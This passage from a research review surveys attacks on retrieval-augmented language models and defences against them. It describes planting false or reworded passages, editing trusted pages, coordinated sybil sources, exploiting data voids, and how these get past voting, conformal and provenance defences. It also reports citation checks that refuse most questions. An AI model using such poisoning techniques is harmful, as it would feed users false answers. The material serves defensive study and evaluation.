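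Liu and colleagues tested false passages in their NOVA experiments. Contradictory passages increased calibration error by 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 35% in a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Adding two irrelevant passages also worsened calibration and raised the models' average confidence.

They then trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to follow three rules. If passages contradict each other, the model should answer and rate its confidence from its own knowledge. It should do the same if no passage helps. It should ignore irrelevant passages. In the roughly 2,000 training examples, the model first judged each passage, then whether the passages agreed, and finally gave an answer and a confidence rating.

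Training lowered average ECE from 0.41 to 0.30 and raised average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered ECE to 0.35. With ordinary search results, training lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues cite a standard under which an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory, and in the main test all four models still exceeded that level after training.

NOVA's training examples always paired a false passage with a correct one, so the model could learn from a visible conflict. When all the passages contain the same falsehood, there is no conflict to trigger the rule. Even when passages do conflict, relying on the model's own knowledge helps only if the model knows the answer.

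In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied passages that were irrelevant rather than false. They tested Llama models on English questions and Qwen models on Chinese ones, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers to each question.

They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. The figures below exclude refusals.

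| Retrieved passages | English questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 helpful, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| 5 helpful, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |

One helpful passage was enough to restore calibration, even among 19 irrelevant ones. This helps a system whose retriever returns many irrelevant passages, but it offers little protection against poisoning. A planted passage among nine irrelevant ones is also the only passage that answers the question, so the model's repeated answers would probably agree on the false answer.

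Irrelevant passages also led the models to refuse questions they could have answered. Qwen2.5-7B refused none of these questions without documents but 36% of them with ten irrelevant passages. R-tuning, a common method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it has previously failed, increased this rate to 68%. Training on examples that included irrelevant passages lowered it to 27% and raised the combined share of correct answers and justified refusals from 29% to 62%.

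Zhou and colleagues also tried a gate that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved passages, then chooses whether to rely on the passages or on the model's own knowledge. Refusal is an option only if neither seems adequate. With ten irrelevant passages and no extra training, the gate cut unnecessary refusals from 77% under a simple threshold to 28%, and good outcomes rose from 44% to 52%.

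### True but incomplete evidence

A model can also become overconfident when the evidence it reads is true but incomplete. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 160 questions that each required three linked facts, and included zero to three of those facts in the prompt.

Lathkar's measure, a form of AUROC, is the chance that the model's answer sounded more confident on a question where a more thorough retrieval method had beaten the ordinary one than on a question where it had not. A value above 0.5 suggests that confident wording is a warning sign. The value was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three.

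Lathkar concludes that confirming a single fact makes the model more confident when it fills in the rest from memory. The evidence for this increase is weak. With 160 questions, each value has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, and the reported significance tests compare the values with 0.5, not with each other. The classification of the questions also stayed fixed as facts were added, so the measure does not show whether the answers became right or wrong.

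The proposed remedy was a prompt that tells the model how many of the facts it has and asks it to express uncertainty about the rest. Lathkar reports a drop in score from 0.656 to 0.538, but the first figure comes from Claude and the second from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.564 without the prompt, so its improvement was only 0.026.

### Better ratings without checking the evidence

Some methods improve confidence ratings without addressing unreliable passages. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same multiple-choice answers, presented either as the model's own or as a user's. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked for a confidence rating. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improves calibration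 without retraining, though the experiment did not involve retrieval.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rewards used in training. A correct answer earns about 1 point. A wrong answer loses at least 1 point, and more if the model was confident, up to 1.5 points at full confidence. The reward for declining to answer depends on the model's other attempts at the same question, and is positive if they suggest that the model would probably be wrong more than half the time.

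This lowered ECE by an average of 31% across two models and three standard question sets. The reward uses the known correct answers, so in principle it could also train a model to rely less on certain kinds of false text, but only if the training documents included such text.

### Why a confident answer can still be false

A confidence score depends on the retrieved text, so a planted passage that reads like a genuine one can receive the same score. A calibrated score of 95% means that 95% of the answers were correct in similar-looking earlier cases. The score reflects how well the text supports the answer, so it is a good guide to truth only while similar-looking text remains as reliable as it was during calibration.

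In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 questions. Its gate passes 80% of the answers, and 95% of those are correct. An attacker then poisons the evidence for 5% of the questions. The gate still passes 80% of answers both with and without poisoned evidence, but only 10% of the passed answers based on poisoned evidence are correct.

| | Questions | Answers passed | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
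| Before the attack | 1,000 | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| After: clean questions | 950 | 760 | 722 | 38 |
| After: poisoned questions | 50 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| After: all questions | 1,000 | 800 | 726 | 74 |

The number of wrong answers that reach readers rises from 40 to 74, but the pass rate stays at 80%, so an operator who monitors only the pass rate would not notice. Checking 100 displayed answers against outside evidence would reveal about nine errors instead of the usual five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

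The overall calibration figures would also look fairly good. If the gate's scores still average 95%, they are about 4 percentage points too high across all displayed answers, but 85 points too high on the poisoned questions.

Raising the threshold does not help if it affects both groups equally. If the gate passed 40% of each group with the same accuracies, readers would see 363 correct answers and 37 wrong ones, so about 9% of the displayed answers would still be wrong.

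The figure of 74 wrong answers getting through depends heavily on the assumption that both groups pass at the same rate. If conflicting passages lowered the scores so that only 20% of the poisoned answers passed, 47 wrong answers would get through. If the planted text were so clear that all of the poisoned answers passed, the number would be 83.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past examples to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to a complete RAG system. TRAQ gives the reader a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains a correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. Statisticians call this rate "coverage", which is different from the share of questions a system answers.

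The developer starts with a calibration set, here 300 questions with known answers. The software scores each correct answer on how well it fits the model's output, with lower scores for better fits, and sorts the 300 scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 271st score. For each new question, the system keeps every answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

The proof assumes that the new question resembles the calibration questions. Specifically, the questions must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 301 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 271 is 271/301, just over 90%. This holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces larger sets.

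TRAQ applies the method twice. It first selects a set of passages that should include the most relevant one. It then samples 30 answers for each selected passage, groups those with the same meaning, and scores each group by its share of the samples. The final set combines the answers from all the selected passages. If each step fails at most 5% of the time, the whole process fails at most 10% of the time.

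The method also assumes that the retriever's top 20 results include the most relevant passage and that the model answers correctly at least once in 30 tries. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on four datasets, using 1,000 questions from each for which both assumptions held. The sets met the promised rates. This supports the method where its assumptions hold, but does not show that it works when retrieval fails.

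An attacker can invalidate the guarantee by changing the documents after calibration. Suppose an answer must appear in at least 6 of the 30 samples to enter the set. With a genuine passage, "Sam Altman" appears 28 times. If someone edits that passage to name Tim Cook, "Sam Altman" might appear only once, and the set would contain only the false answer. The method gives no warning because it never checks whether the new passage resembles those used in calibration.

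Adding a false passage does less damage to TRAQ than editing the genuine one. As long as the system still selects the genuine passage, "Sam Altman" stays in the set alongside "Tim Cook". The reader sees two answers and has to find out which is correct. To remove the correct answer, the attacker would have to push the genuine passage out of the top 20 or choose a question that no genuine passage answers (a data void).

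The guarantee can also fail without an attacker. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select passages that probably came from the correct source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but they found that the guarantee did not hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

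*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that splits an answer into single claims and deletes those that score below a cut-off. The method is meant to guarantee that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true. That guarantee failed when the test questions differed from the calibration questions and when the researchers added distracting material.

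The guarantee also counts an empty answer as factual. Suppose a filter deletes everything in 30 of 100 answers, and 60 of the remaining 70 contain only true claims. The factuality rate under the guarantee is 90%, but only about 86% of the non-empty answers are free of errors. Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often produced empty answers, and they recommend also reporting the share of non-empty answers.

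### Attempts to repair the guarantee

One fix is to include distracting material in the calibration set so that the set resembles what the system will encounter. This follows from Chen and colleagues' conclusion that calibration data must closely match the system's operating conditions. The fix can work against an attacker only while the attacks resemble those in the calibration set, and the attacker can change methods after seeing the defence.

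*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers a narrower guarantee, which covers only the selection of evidence. A scoring model with no such guarantee produces the verdict. Even the narrower guarantee depends on exchangeability.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses malicious participants in federated systems, where several organisations contribute without pooling all their data. "Byzantine" participants may behave arbitrarily, for example by submitting false calibration scores. Such defences generally have to assume a limit on how many participants are malicious.

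If an operator similarly knows that at most 5% of questions are poisoned, it can assume the system fails on all of them and set a target of 94.8% on the clean questions, which keeps the overall rate at 90% (0.948 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). Everyone then gets larger sets of answers. The guarantee is also only an average, so it could hold even if the system gave the attacker's answer to every poisoned question.

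## ReliabilityRAG and MIRAGE: requiring sources to agree

When a model reads all the retrieved passages together, one planted passage can shape every answer it gives. Several defences instead compare the passages and accept an answer only if enough of them agree. The amount of agreement serves as the confidence score.

### RobustRAG and the arithmetic of a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the defence that halved PoisonedRAG's success in the 2025 benchmark. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into small groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer from its own group. In the simplest version, each group is a single passage.

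Suppose ten passages about OpenAI's CEO produce seven votes for Sam Altman, two for Tim Cook and one "I don't know". Each time an attacker replaces an Altman passage with a Cook passage, Altman's lead shrinks by two, because he loses a vote and Cook gains one.

| Passages replaced | Altman | Cook |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Altman wins after any two replacements, whatever the new passages contain, but three can overturn the result. Xiang and colleagues state the general rule that the leading answer in this kind of vote is safe if its lead among the remaining genuine passages exceeds the number of planted passages. After two replacements, the genuine vote is at worst 5 to 2, a lead of three against two planted passages. After three, it can fall to 4 to 2, a lead of only two against three planted passages.

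This rule lets researchers prove that an answer will stay correct under every attack of a given size without running any. Xiang and colleagues mostly considered one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and they could prove that 38% would stay correct under any such attack. Against PoisonedRAG and prompt injection (planted text that gives the model instructions), it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

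Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. *SMSR* (2026) measured this problem in AI agents that store memories. Honest answers worded in different ways split the vote, so a minority of near-identical malicious answers could win. Counting verdicts instead of exact wording changed the outcome in 12 of 15 scenarios.

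RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords. This suits short answers better than long ones, because a list of keywords loses most of the detail.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also collect a separate answer from each document, but use those answers only to decide which documents the model may read in full. Their method, published in September 2025, has four steps:

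1. The model answers the question from each document alone, and the software drops any document that yields "I don't know".
2. A support checker compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.5, the software draws a link between the two documents. The result is a contradiction graph.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents with no links between them. If several sets tie, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
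4. The model answers the question again from that set.

Ten documents give the software 1,024 possible sets to test, and twenty give about a million, which it can test in milliseconds. For longer lists, it draws small random samples, has the model answer from each sample, and applies the same procedure to those answers. In the tests with 50 documents, it drew 20 samples of two, with weights that made each draw about 175 times as likely to pick the top-ranked document as the last one.

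The guarantee is easiest to see with a perfect contradiction checker. The genuine documents all agree, so they form a set without links. Any set without links that contains a false document must leave out every genuine one. As long as fewer than half of the documents are false, the genuine set is larger and is selected.

For an imperfect checker, the proof assumes that at most one document in five is false, that the checker's error rates are low, and that its errors are independent. Under those conditions, the chance that a false document gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. In simulations with ten documents, where the checker missed 20% to 40% of the contradictions between true and false documents, false ones rarely got through until there were about three of them.

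The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 100 RealtimeQA questions. The model received ten documents per question, and in the attacks the researchers replaced one with false text.

| | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was larger on biographies, where one small model, also without an attack, scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG. The extra steps added less than half a second per question with ten documents.

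The guarantee covers only documents relevant to the question, and ordinary search results contain few of those. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues collected, only 26% of the documents for RealtimeQA questions and 19% for TriviaQA questions contained the correct answer word for word. That is two or three documents in ten, so two or three planted pages could equal them in number. Before testing several false documents at once, the researchers replaced irrelevant documents with rephrased copies of relevant ones. With four of ten documents under attack, ReliabilityRAG then answered 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. An ordinary search would give both methods a smaller honest majority.

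### Can search rank stand for reliability?

Because ReliabilityRAG uses rank, it is strong against a false page far down the results and weaker against one at the top. In a test with 50 documents, a page carrying planted instructions reached the final selection on 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and under 1% when it ranked last. The attack succeeded on about 22% of questions when the page ranked first, where RobustRAG did better, and on about 1% when it ranked last. An attack adapted to get past the contradiction check got the top-ranked page selected on 72% of questions, but the system's accuracy did not fall.

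Shen and colleagues defend the use of rank on the grounds that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, so a false page rarely gets to the top. Xiang and colleagues chose not to use rank because attackers can manipulate it too. The experiments do not settle the disagreement, because the researchers chose the false document's position. They had also reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, so the ranks no longer reflected Google's assessment of the sites. In a data void, such as the one around hot-dog-eating journalists, a false page can rank first with little effort.

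### MIRAGE: a graph of claims and a gate

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, published in July 2026, compare single sentences instead of whole documents, which suits long answers. MIRAGE retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim. It pairs claims from different passages that share enough words, and a support checker decides whether each pair agrees or conflicts. For up to eight prominent claims, it also searches for passages that dispute them. Each claim then receives a score:

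score = ln(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × trust in the site + 0.3 × search relevance

The software weighs the claims' scores and agreements against their contradictions, and removes claims one at a time for as long as this improves the balance. A gate then passes the remaining claims to the model if they come from at least two web domains and contradictions make up no more than 98% of the links between the claims. Otherwise the model receives no documents and answers from its own knowledge.

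The paper describes the claims MIRAGE keeps as having support from several sources, but neither condition requires each claim to have that support. In the paper's worked example, about Alan Turing, MIRAGE keeps two claims that agree on his dates and a third, about the Turing machine, that no other source supports. It keeps the third because it comes from a trusted university site. The limit on contradictions is also very loose, since it would allow 49 contradictions for every agreement.

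To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite genuine web passages in four ways:

- "Unambiguous" changes alter one checkable fact, such as moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva.
- "Conflicting" text contradicts the original on a key point. One example dates the United Nations Charter to 1950 instead of 1945.
- "Misleading" text slants the account, as when it calls the hacker Kevin Mitnick's crimes "minor offenses".
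- "Fabricated" text adds invented details, such as a false nickname for the America's Cup trophy.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average score, out of 100, on four sets of questions that call for long answers. The score rises with the number of claims supported by a web search and falls with the number of unsupported claims. Without any documents, the model scored 75.9.

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | Questions on which the gate let documents through |
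|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87% |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 49% |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

When every passage was altered, the gate blocked every question, so the score of 78.0 comes from what the model already knew. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the small gain over 75.9 comes from a more cautious prompt. On biographies, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5 with genuine passages and 59.0 with none, so blocking genuine passages there would lower the score considerably. The fallback answer also has no source, so a system with a citation gate would have to reject it.

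The reason the gate blocked so well is less clear. Dropping the requirement for two domains lowered the score on fully altered passages from 78 to 57, while dropping the check on contradictions lowered it only to 74. Yet the altered passages were rewrites of the same pages, so they should have come from just as many domains. A possible explanation is that the rewriting prompt forbade web addresses, and MIRAGE labels a passage "unknown" if it cannot find one. In that case, the gate's success was partly a result of how the researchers built the test, because a real planted page has an address.

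### Reliability scores and where they come from

Other methods rely more heavily on a score for each source. The simplest use of such a score is to discard every document below a threshold, which can also throw away useful material. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, keep all the documents but reduce the attention that the model pays to the less credible ones. They multiply the attention weights on each document by its adjusted score:

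adjusted score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

CrAM does this only in some of the model's attention heads, the components that compute these weights. It selects the heads that contributed most to wrong answers on a small set of trial questions. The adjustment can be severe. Three documents with credibility scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 receive 1, 0.5 and 0, so the selected heads give no weight to the last document even though its score is close to the others. The remaining heads can still use it.

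With four genuine documents, Llama3-8B answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Adding one false document cut this to 36.8%. Stating the credibility scores in the prompt raised accuracy to 53.5%, and CrAM raised it to 64.4%. But the scores in this test were perfect, so discarding the false document would have restored the original 64.3%. Reducing attention to suspect documents, as CrAM does, is more useful when the scores are imperfect. Deng and colleagues report that CrAM was also more accurate than discarding documents when GPT-3.5 supplied the scores. However, in later tests reported in *RAGSentinel* (2026), attacks on CrAM often succeeded more than 30% of the time.

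A system can also apply a reliability score earlier, when it ranks documents. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. The weights, which they set by hand, ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with blogs at 0.50. A peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.67 and rank above an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.9, which would score 0.27.

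They tested this in July 2026 on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them false. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But false documents still filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and on two questions their number increased. False documents with a respectable source label were harder to push down the ranking. The authors point out that an attacker who knew about the weights could supply such a label.

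None of these scores measures whether a particular page is true. MIRAGE assigns trust from the web address, with 0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.8 for government and university sites, 0.5 for commercial addresses and 0.2 for forums. Encyclopaedia Britannica has a commercial address, so it gets the same 0.5 as an online shop. In *TrustRAG* (2026), a blockchain-based system unrelated to the TrustRAG in the 2025 benchmark, a committee of validators approves documents. Its designers state that a high score reflects the committee's endorsement, not the truth of the content. A system could instead leave the judgement to the language model. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models ranked types of source by credibility in much the same order, but that repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could reverse their preference.

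If someone alters a page on a trusted site, a score based on the site stays the same. In MIRAGE's Turing example, a false claim that Turing was born in 1913 and later led the Manhattan Project scores 0.343 because it appears on a little-trusted blog. On a university site it would score 0.643, just above the 0.637 of the true claim about the Turing machine, and would replace that claim in the top three. The full method would also count the false claim's contradictions with the other claims against it. An intruder on a trusted site would therefore do more damage with a falsehood that no other page addresses.

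### When several sources are really one

Eletter and colleagues base MIRAGE on the idea that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. That holds if sources err independently. Suppose three pages each have a 10% chance of getting a date wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if two of the pages copied the date from the third.

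Copying is common in the sources that AI search tools cite. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed a correctness check, but 33% cited several web pages that traced back to the same original source. Each of those citations would still pass a support check.

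Counting web domains does not solve this, because one owner can run many sites. The false report that Trump had died of rabies appeared on Reddit and WKNA49, which meets MIRAGE's minimum of two domains. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may rate coordinated falsehoods as trustworthy. Their tests did little to test this weakness, because GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately and nothing in that process would lead it to repeat the same error.

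Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested coordinated falsehoods directly. They gave a model ten passages, of which six supported the same false answer, two supported the correct one and two were filler. The six false passages were either copies of one text or reworded versions that looked like separate sources. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, on 500 questions.

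| Reply | Six identical copies | Six reworded versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answer | 16% | 19% |
| Attacker's answer | 4% | 23% |
| Refusal | 38% | 31% |
| Another wrong answer | 41% | 27% |

The model repeated the false answer nearly six times as often when the passages were reworded to look independent as when they were identical copies. Identical copies still did harm, mostly by causing refusals and other errors. A filter that compares the words in two passages caught every set of identical copies and none of the reworded sets. A filter based on embeddings caught 86% of the reworded sets while flagging about 2% of genuine pairs of passages on the same topic. When set to catch 99%, it flagged 12% of the genuine pairs. Ten genuine passages on one topic make 45 pairs, so at that setting an operator could expect about five false alarms per question.

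Six false passages out of ten exceed the claimed limits of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. Xiang and colleagues argue that no defence can work once malicious passages outnumber useful ones, because even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone. Both they and Shen and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to take over so many search results. Later work makes the same assumption. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples small sets of the retrieved texts and merges their embeddings before the model writes its answer. Its default test poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20%, rounded down).

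Zhao and colleagues propose counting original sources instead of pages. They trained a small model to trace each cited page to its origin, check for conflicts, and grade the answer's use of evidence from 1 to 7. When they used these grades as the reward to train another model, its average grade from an independent judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on 512 questions. The grade measures how an answer handles its evidence, not whether it is true. The grading model sees only the retrieved text and details such as the site, date and authority level, so it could easily miss that two sites secretly have the same owner.

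Counting origins instead of pages also weakens honest majorities. If all seven pages that name Sam Altman reprint one news agency report, and the two that name Tim Cook belong to one attacker, a 7–2 majority becomes a 1–1 tie.

### True facts that only one source reports

Some true facts may appear in only one source, such as a court ruling posted only on the court's website or a council decision covered by one local newspaper. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both set aside passages that yield "I don't know", so if only one page gives an answer, they accept it. This allows them to accept a true fact from a single source, but also a false claim from a single page in a data void.

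MIRAGE is stricter if all the usable claims come from one site. It then blocks the documents, and the model answers from memory, where recent or obscure facts are least likely to be found. If other sites contribute claims on related matters, a claim that only one site makes can still pass. Under Zhao and colleagues' grading scheme, an honest answer that rests on one original source can score no higher than 3, even if it is true.

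A majority can also be out of date. On the day a company replaces its CEO, one announcement may name the new CEO while nine older pages name the old one. A vote would favour the old name by 9 to 1, which looks like strong confidence. The grading scheme accounts for how recent the conflicting sources are, and search rank may help if the search engine favours new pages.

Sources can contradict each other even when nobody has tampered with them. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) compared handbooks that medical institutions give to transplant patients and found disagreements between them. Better retrieval revealed many more disagreements than earlier estimates had suggested. A system that keeps only the largest consistent set would hide one institution's advice from the patient. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours the highest-ranked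 documents in such cases. They suggest that a future version could detect several large consistent sets and either present each view or ask the user what they meant.

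## The building-regulations experiment: provenance, citation checks and refusals compared

A single official text decides what a building rule is, so counting how many sources agree makes little sense. If that text requires an escape stair to be 1,000 mm wide, ten websites with another figure do not change the requirement. A system that answers questions about the rules can instead check whether each document is official. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, tested this approach on UK building guidance and compared it with a citation check and a table of known values.

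The work is a thesis from November 2026. The hypotheses and pass marks date from 4 October, before the first attack, so the results could not have influenced the pass marks.

### The system and the attacks

The experiment used LightRAG, an open-source program that adds a graph to ordinary RAG. During indexing, a language model reads each chunk of text, picks out the things mentioned in it and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. If several documents mention the same thing, LightRAG merges the information into one description. When a user asks a question, the prompt contains the retrieved chunks and the relevant descriptions.

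The collection held two official volumes, cut into 850 chunks. The main one was the merged Approved Documents, the government's guidance on meeting the regulations. Most of the 150 test questions asked for a number, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and 93 concerned provisions that bear directly on life safety. A DeepSeek model wrote the answers, which varied from run to run, so He ran every question three times.

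An attack counted as successful only if the reply gave the attacker's value, gave none of the correct values and was not a refusal. There were four attacks:

- The text attack added up to five passages per question, each stating a false value in the style of the regulations. With five passages, it succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions in most of the three runs.
- The graph attack made false claims about where a provision applies and aimed at the relations in the graph. It succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions.
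- The fabricated-amendment attack announced that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. It covered three cases.
- The adaptive attack reworked the planted text with knowledge of the defences, in one version for each defence.

One planted passage was enough for the text attack to reach the model every time. Planting five passages instead of one raised the share of planted text among the cited references from about 22% to 42%, and attack success from 13% to 24% of answers. With five passages, the correct value was missing from 61% of answers, so the strict definition of success leaves out much of the damage.

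### Three defences

The manifest filter checks chunks against a manifest, a list of approved documents that records each one's file name, source and hash. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if even a single character changes. A chunk gains one point if its file is on the manifest and another if the hash matches. It loses one point if the software cannot trace it to the manifest. An approved chunk scores 2 and an unknown one scores −1.

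The filter combines this score with the chunk's similarity to the question and a penalty for suspicious signs such as near-duplicates. It then passes the best 20 chunks to the model. In one run with all the defences on, retrieval still returned about 55 planted chunks as candidates for each poisoned question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document. The filter ranked the planted chunks low because their files were not on the list, without checking whether their contents were true.

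The value table holds 145 rows taken from the official text, each with a subject, a comparison, a value and a unit. One row might record that a certain stair must be at least 800 mm wide. The software removes any relation in the graph whose number conflicts with the matching row.

The citation check is a citation gate applied to each sentence. If a support checker finds that the cited evidence contradicts a sentence or does not entail it, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

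### Results for all eight combinations

He tested all eight on/off combinations of the defences against the graph attack. The collection contained planted passages for 72 of the 150 questions. In the table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Defences switched on | Attack success | Refusals, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
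| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Manifest | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Value table | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Manifest and value table | 1.9% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Manifest and citation check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Value table and citation check | 4.6% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

The pass mark was half the undefended attack success rate, or 7.9%. Six of the seven defended configurations met it, all except the value table used alone. But the four that included the citation check met it by refusing most questions. The two configurations with the best attack success rate, 0%, each answered fewer than one in five poisoned questions correctly, while the undefended system answered 42% correctly.

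The citation check achieved little by itself. The 72 poisoned questions produced 216 replies over three runs. Without a defence, 91 were correct and 34 gave the attacker's answer. With the citation check, the system refused 156 times. Of the other 60 replies, 10 were correct, 10 gave the attacker's answer and 40 were incomplete or otherwise wrong. The attacker's share of the displayed answers was therefore 17%, slightly more than the 16% without a defence, and the correct share fell from 42% to 17%.

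The thesis's totals also imply that the citation check refused clean questions more often (79%) than poisoned ones (72%). With the manifest filter off, the checker was more confident on average in the wrong answers it passed that cited planted passages (0.74) than in correct answers (0.64), because the planted text supported the false claims.

Adding the citation check to the manifest filter removed the last 5 of the attacker's answers, but it also cut the number of correct answers from 185 to 42. The manifest filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 44 percentage points when used alone but by only 15 points when the citation check was already on, a difference that testing each defence separately would not have shown.

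He recommends publishing every attack success rate together with the share of questions answered and the accuracy when refusals are counted as wrong. Pereira and colleagues had separated refusals from correct answers in their experiments, but none of the defence papers reviewed in the thesis reported a refusal rate. Some reported accuracy under attack, which lets a reader partly infer the refusal rate.

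A second layered defence shows the same pattern. In *RAG-H*, Ceraku built a system for security analysts that checks where new documents come from, favours credible ones in the search, and declines or refers the question to an analyst when its confidence is too low. The test collection had 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned. The defence lowered accuracy on both the clean and the poisoned collection, because refusals counted as wrong. The median share of poisoned documents among the five retrieved fell only from about 0.6 to 0.4. Replies came faster, largely because refusals are shorter than answers.

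Ceraku defends this trade-off by arguing that a confident error harms a security team more than a delay does. That is reasonable if the system refuses mainly when the evidence is bad. In the building-regulations test it refused regardless of the evidence, and a compliance assistant that refuses four out of five honest questions would soon lose its users.

The manifest filter's task was easier because the manifest listed every genuine document and no planted ones. On the clean questions, all chunks therefore had the same provenance score, so it could not affect their order. The filter's other signals can lower accuracy. In a separate test on a clean collection, the version used here left accuracy unchanged, but a variant that compared the candidates with a different part of the graph search lowered it by 32 percentage points.

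All the results come from one system, one model and one author, who also wrote the questions and reviewed the scoring. A second language model, used as a judge, agreed with the scoring on 50 of 58 explanatory answers. The author had also registered a test of the defences against the text attack, the stronger of the two attacks, but did not run it. The gap between the manifest filter and the citation check is too large for most of these limitations to explain, and it appeared again in two later batches with corrected software.

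### Why the checker never found a contradiction

The support checker could return four verdicts on a sentence: entailed, neutral, contradicted, or in conflict, meaning that some evidence supported the sentence and some contradicted it. In the main batch, every refusal it triggered followed a neutral verdict. It never returned a verdict of contradicted or in conflict, even though many passages in the collection contained false claims.

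The cause was that LightRAG's references name the file an answer came from but not the passage. The two official files averaged 425 chunks each, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A provision on drainage, for example, neither supports nor contradicts a sentence about stair width, so the verdict is neutral, which was enough to withhold the answer. Almost every sentence that did not closely follow the source text failed.

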